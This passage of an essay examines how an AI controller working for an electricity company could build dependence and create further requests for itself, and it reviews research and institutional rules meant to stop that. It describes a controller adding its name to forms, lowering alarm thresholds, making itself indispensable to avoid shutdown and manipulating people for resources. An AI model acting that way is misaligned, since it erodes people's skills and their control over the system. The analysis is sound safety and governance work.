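A forecast can also create a need for help. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction bankrupts the company, and the system receives the top score for accuracy. A controller could similarly forecast that the electricity company will need help with 40 faults next month. The electricity company would then book that help, making the forecast come true.

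Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove this incentive with a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. The reward is

R = E × S(outcome, answer)

where E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average result for an honest forecast, such as minus the squared error. The oracle earns nothing from answers that people read, so it has no reason to use them to influence anyone.

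Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody read the forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. If someone read it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 and was forecast to earn 6 earned 7.8. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read the forecast, but its error when someone did never disappeared, because it was still predicting what would happen if the forecast went unread.

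The method suits predictions better than repair plans because the company has to score answers that nobody has read. It can check an unread forecast against next month's fault count, but it could score an unread repair plan only by letting an automatic system carry it out. Learning is also slow, because if the system hides 5% of answers, a monthly forecast produces one scored answer every 20 months on average.

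Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. It must maximize only the reward for its next answer, because a series of safe answers could be dangerous in combination. The electricity company could let a controller choose from 50 approved repair procedures, which would stop it from adding its name to the incident form. But the controller also couldn't suggest a better procedure that wasn't on the list. Operators who always received the right procedure might still forget how to choose for themselves.

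### Cutting the path through later requests

A developer may want the controller to care about the future without gaining from the host's future requests. One way to separate the two is with a diagram that has arrows from the controller's action to its effects, and from those effects to its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to identify from such diagrams which variables a system could benefit from controlling. The worrying path here runs from the controller's action to the host's requests and then to the reward.

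*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing one such path from the score while keeping the others. It applies this to "delicate state", which is anything easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's preferences. The developer scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action.

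In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. The agent with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

The table applies this to the electricity company. Each later request is worth 1 to the controller, and the default is 20 requests a month.

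| What the controller does | Value of this visit | Requests next month | Ordinary score | Score with requests held at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its repairs | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Explains its repairs and adds its name to the form | 9 | 40 | 49 | 29 |
| Repairs faster without explaining | 11 | 30 | 41 | 31 |

An ordinary controller adds its name to the form. The path-specific controller doesn't, but it stops explaining its repairs, because skipping the explanations makes the present visit go better. The company still makes the ten extra requests, though they are now a side effect and not the controller's aim. Unlike a purely myopic controller, this one could still get credit for a repair that lasts ten years.

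The researchers found a similar limit in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The new objective slowed but didn't stop the change in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, because the simulation made people like whatever they saw.

In that test, the researchers protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. For an invited controller, loyalty means that people call it again. A developer who copied the researchers' choice would therefore leave the controller with an incentive to get itself called again, and request-gated authority needs that incentive removed.

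The method also requires estimating how many requests the host would make under the default action, which is as hard to observe as the counterfactual request rate. The researchers point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers need simulations or further assumptions. Their agent would also take the short path if the person fell into the river by accident. Similarly, a controller with this objective wouldn't arrange for the company's senior operator to retire, but it might have no reason to train her successor.

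### Making it safe to send the controller away

Dependence also weakens a host's power to end a visit. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three requirements:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse.
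- Caution: shutting it down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

Carey and Everitt added caution as a requirement because a system could obey every instruction and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable". A well-informed person would then have good reason not to switch it off.

The designer can choose any neutral level. If it is the electricity company's performance before the controller's first visit, a controller that left the company dependent would fail the test. Each month the company has 30 faults that its operators have forgotten how to fix. Working alone, they now need 8.5 hours for each instead of 2.5, so the company would lose 180 hours a month compared with before the first visit.

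Caution is an average, so a controller can pass even if dismissing it would occasionally be disastrous. If sending the controller away left the company better off by 1 on 95% of days and worse off by 10 on the other 5%, the average would be a gain of 0.45. The controller would pass, but the company might not dare dismiss it during a storm.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties benefits the person on average. However, their definition concerns requests to stop, and an induced request is a request to start. They acknowledge that the system could still manipulate people about other things if it did enough good to compensate. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A controller could likewise repair the network well and talk the company into another visit.

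The definition also requires constant supervision, and nobody can check vigilance and caution without knowing what is good for the person. If a developer could fully program in that knowledge, the person's instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects. For a controller, this could mean preferring a repair that operators can undo.

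They also analyse indifference methods, which compensate a system for whatever it loses when people shut it down. Compensating a controller for the value of each missed invitation would avoid the problem with a flat penalty per request, because the amount would vary with the request's value. But an indifferent controller has no particular reason to keep the host well informed, so it might not mention that a fault is easy to fix.

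### What selection can bring back

All these objectives apply during training, but the developer still has to decide which versions of the controller to keep. A variant that hosts call back slightly more often can displace the others within a few dozen rounds, even if every variant is myopic. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), this kind of selection already happens when companies use AI agents, since a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one.

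Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection alone can do. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In the other, they paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced but nothing for wrong answers. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using altered copies of successful agents' instructions.

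The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. In a comparison group with random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could have been due to chance. Rewriting the instructions therefore doesn't explain the drop in the second market.

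Accuracy fell in the second market because shorter answers were cheaper and also less accurate, even though no one was selecting for wrong answers. A developer that ignored callbacks and kept its cheapest controllers could have the same problem. Explaining a repair takes time, so the controllers it kept might be the ones that taught operators least.

Selection can undo careful training that worked at first. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI systems and finds that control can change how common each type is at first, but not which type later selection favours. Selection can't produce a type that is absent, but an update might introduce it. The paper concludes that people have to keep rewarding the behaviour they want.

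A developer could do this by choosing controllers according to how well hosts manage on their own six months after a visit. This would be slow and expensive, and hosts would have to agree to the tests. Sending hosts a different variant of the controller each time is easier, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this kind of swapping only delayed the problem in the news simulation. Readers' interests changed less at first but more in the end, because swapping eventually made the recommender more accurate.

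### What developers tell their models about reliance

AI companies already publish rules about encouraging people to rely on their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their coding.

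OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under a section added in October 2025, models should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Under another rule, they shouldn't pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, or accumulate resources such as credentials.

OpenAI's rule against pursuing revenue would prohibit a controller from deliberately creating work for itself, but it doesn't cover a repair made in good faith that leaves operators out of practice. Anthropic's rule applies whatever the model intended, but the electricity company's calls about faults it can no longer fix could still pass that rule's test of reflection. Neither rule requires a host to be able to manage without the model.

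### Restoring the old settings by default

The company can protect itself against some footholds even if the developer's rules fail. Before the controller enters, the company could copy its alarm thresholds, forms, approval rules and sensor calibrations to a place the controller can't reach. When the controller leaves, the company would restore the saved versions, except where a named employee decides to keep a change and records why.

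This makes the default favor the company, because the controller's name now comes off the form if nobody acts, whereas before it stayed. In the earlier example with two causes, restoring the alarm threshold alone would reduce requests from 80 a month to about 30.

But restoring the old settings also undoes good repairs. If the controller lowered a threshold because a new hospital had no backup generator, raising it again could put patients at risk. The company should decide which changes to safety settings to keep before the visit ends. It also has to test the restored settings together, because an old threshold combined with recalibrated sensors may behave like neither the old system nor the new one.

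Restoration can't bring back a retired operator or a lost skill, and it doesn't undo a manager's new habit of asking why nobody called the controller.

### Expiry dates that someone else renews

An expiry date ends the controller's cover unless someone renews it. This restrains the controller only if the reviewer is willing to refuse. Suppose the cover comes up for renewal every three months and stops being useful just after a renewal. If the reviewer refuses an unnecessary renewal half the time, the cover will last another six months on average. If the reviewer refuses only one time in ten, it will last 30 months on average, compared with ten months if it renewed automatically but had a 10% chance of being cancelled each month.

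Renewing emergency powers easily becomes routine. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president, who also uses the emergency powers, renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

Giving the decision to others helps only partly. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. This shows that a temporary power can become permanent through a single vote. The expiry dates didn't necessarily fail, though, because some of the provisions may have been worth keeping.

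The company could rule that out by giving every renewal its own expiry date. It could also leave the decision to managers who didn't work with the controller and whose departments wouldn't lose staff or money if it left. They would know less about the work, though, and might end cover that the control room needed. An expiry date wouldn't change skills, forms or thresholds, so the company might let the cover lapse and then ask for the controller again the next morning.

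### One party to diagnose and another to repair

A controller that both diagnoses and repairs faults has an incentive to recommend its own services. That incentive disappears if the diagnosis is made by another party that gains nothing from the repair.

South Korea tried something similar in 2000, when it stopped most doctors from selling the medicines they prescribed. Sylvia Park, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found in 2005 that antibiotic prescribing fell from about 81% to 73% of patients with viral illnesses, which antibiotics can't treat, and hardly changed for those with bacterial illnesses. The rule seems to have reduced unnecessary treatment more than necessary treatment. But most patients with viral illnesses still got antibiotics, so habit and patients' expectations may have mattered more than the profit from selling drugs.

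Separation also means paying for a diagnosis on top of each visit. In the earlier example, unnecessary follow-ups after 28% of visits raised the company's requests from 20 a month to about 28. If an independent engineer recommended unnecessary follow-ups only 5% of the time, there would be about 21 requests. The company would save about seven visits a month but pay for 21 diagnoses, so the rule would save money only if a diagnosis cost less than a third of a visit.

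The two parties also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if both used the same AI model. Separation does nothing for an operator who correctly asks for help with a fault they used to be able to fix.

### A wait before the next invitation

A waiting period would stop the company from calling the controller about routine faults for some weeks after it leaves, so all the operators would go back to working without it at the same time.

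Lambiotte's model of skill loss suggests how long the wait should be. If an operator starts with no skill and relearns at a rate r per week, it takes

ln(1 / (1 − b)) / r

weeks of working alone to become as good as the controller's help, which is worth b. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.2, that is about four and a half weeks. If relearning is half as fast, it is about nine.

The other rules affect this number. If the controller's easier form stays in place and raises b to 0.85, operators relearning at 0.2 a week need nine and a half weeks instead of four and a half, and Lambiotte's simulations suggest they would still gradually go back to calling. The company should therefore restore the old form before it starts the wait.

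European Union law imposes a much longer wait on auditors. A listed company must normally change its audit firm after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four. This prevents a comfortable relationship from continuing indefinitely, but it also removes the people who know the accounts best. The electricity company would have the same problem if only the controller understood a recurring fault.

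A wait also slows repairs, and operators may hold requests about faults until it ends. The company should count those delayed requests before concluding that the wait reduced its need for help.

### Practice, and a register of what the company has handed over

Regular unassisted work could prevent some skill loss. *HAIF*, the framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends that teams that delegate a kind of work to AI also schedule some of it as tasks people must do without AI. In its invented example, a developer notices that she hasn't written a software test from scratch in three months, so the team schedules some tests for people to write.

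It is unclear how much practice is enough. In Park's simulation, keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI left people with less than a third of full skill. There is better evidence from aviation about what to practise. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests that the electricity company should practise working out what has gone wrong as well as operating the switches.

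Besides recommending practice, the electricity company would have to record which operators practised, on what kinds of faults, and how well they did. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in 2013, but three years later the transport department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

It could keep those results in the same register as its delegated tasks. In *HAIF*, an AI system must complete three, five or eight successful work cycles, depending on the level, before it can work more independently. Any team member can reduce its independence without formal approval, so it is easier to take work back than to hand it over.

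*HAIF* has not been evaluated in the field, and it acknowledges that busy teams may drop competence checks first. A register won't show that an alarm threshold has changed the amount of work unless someone records the threshold in it too. If operators practise only common faults, the company may still have nobody who knows how to reroute power during an unusual one.

### When help can't wait

These rules could leave people without electricity while a manager looks for the right form. If the fault is urgent, the company might reasonably accept a foothold to get the power back an hour sooner.

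Most of the rules needn't delay repairs. The company can copy its settings automatically every night, enter the visit in the register afterwards, and schedule practice for quiet days. An expiry date takes effect only at the end. Only the waiting period and the separate diagnosis would delay an urgent repair, so the company could suspend those two rules in an emergency. If five of its 80 monthly requests were urgent, it could still apply both rules to the other 75.

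The exemption needs a definition that the controller can't easily change. If a severe alarm were enough to qualify, the controller could qualify more often by lowering the alarm threshold. The company could instead require that at least a thousand homes have been without power for 30 minutes, according to customers' meters. This would rule out some useful early help, such as preventing a power cut that an experienced operator can see coming. The company could let the operator call the controller in such cases, provided that someone outside the control room reviewed the decision the next day.

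Emergency access should also end safely. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system running an electricity network, which might be dangerous to switch off abruptly. If the controller's access expired halfway through rerouting power, it could leave the network in a state that nobody understood. The controller should therefore finish or reverse the current operation and hand over to an operator before its access expires. Any further emergency access would then need a new request.

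Even with these precautions, guaranteed help in emergencies gives the company a reason to lay off its standby crew. For the exemption to stay rare, the company has to keep paying for people who can handle an ordinary storm, even in years when the controller could do it more cheaply.
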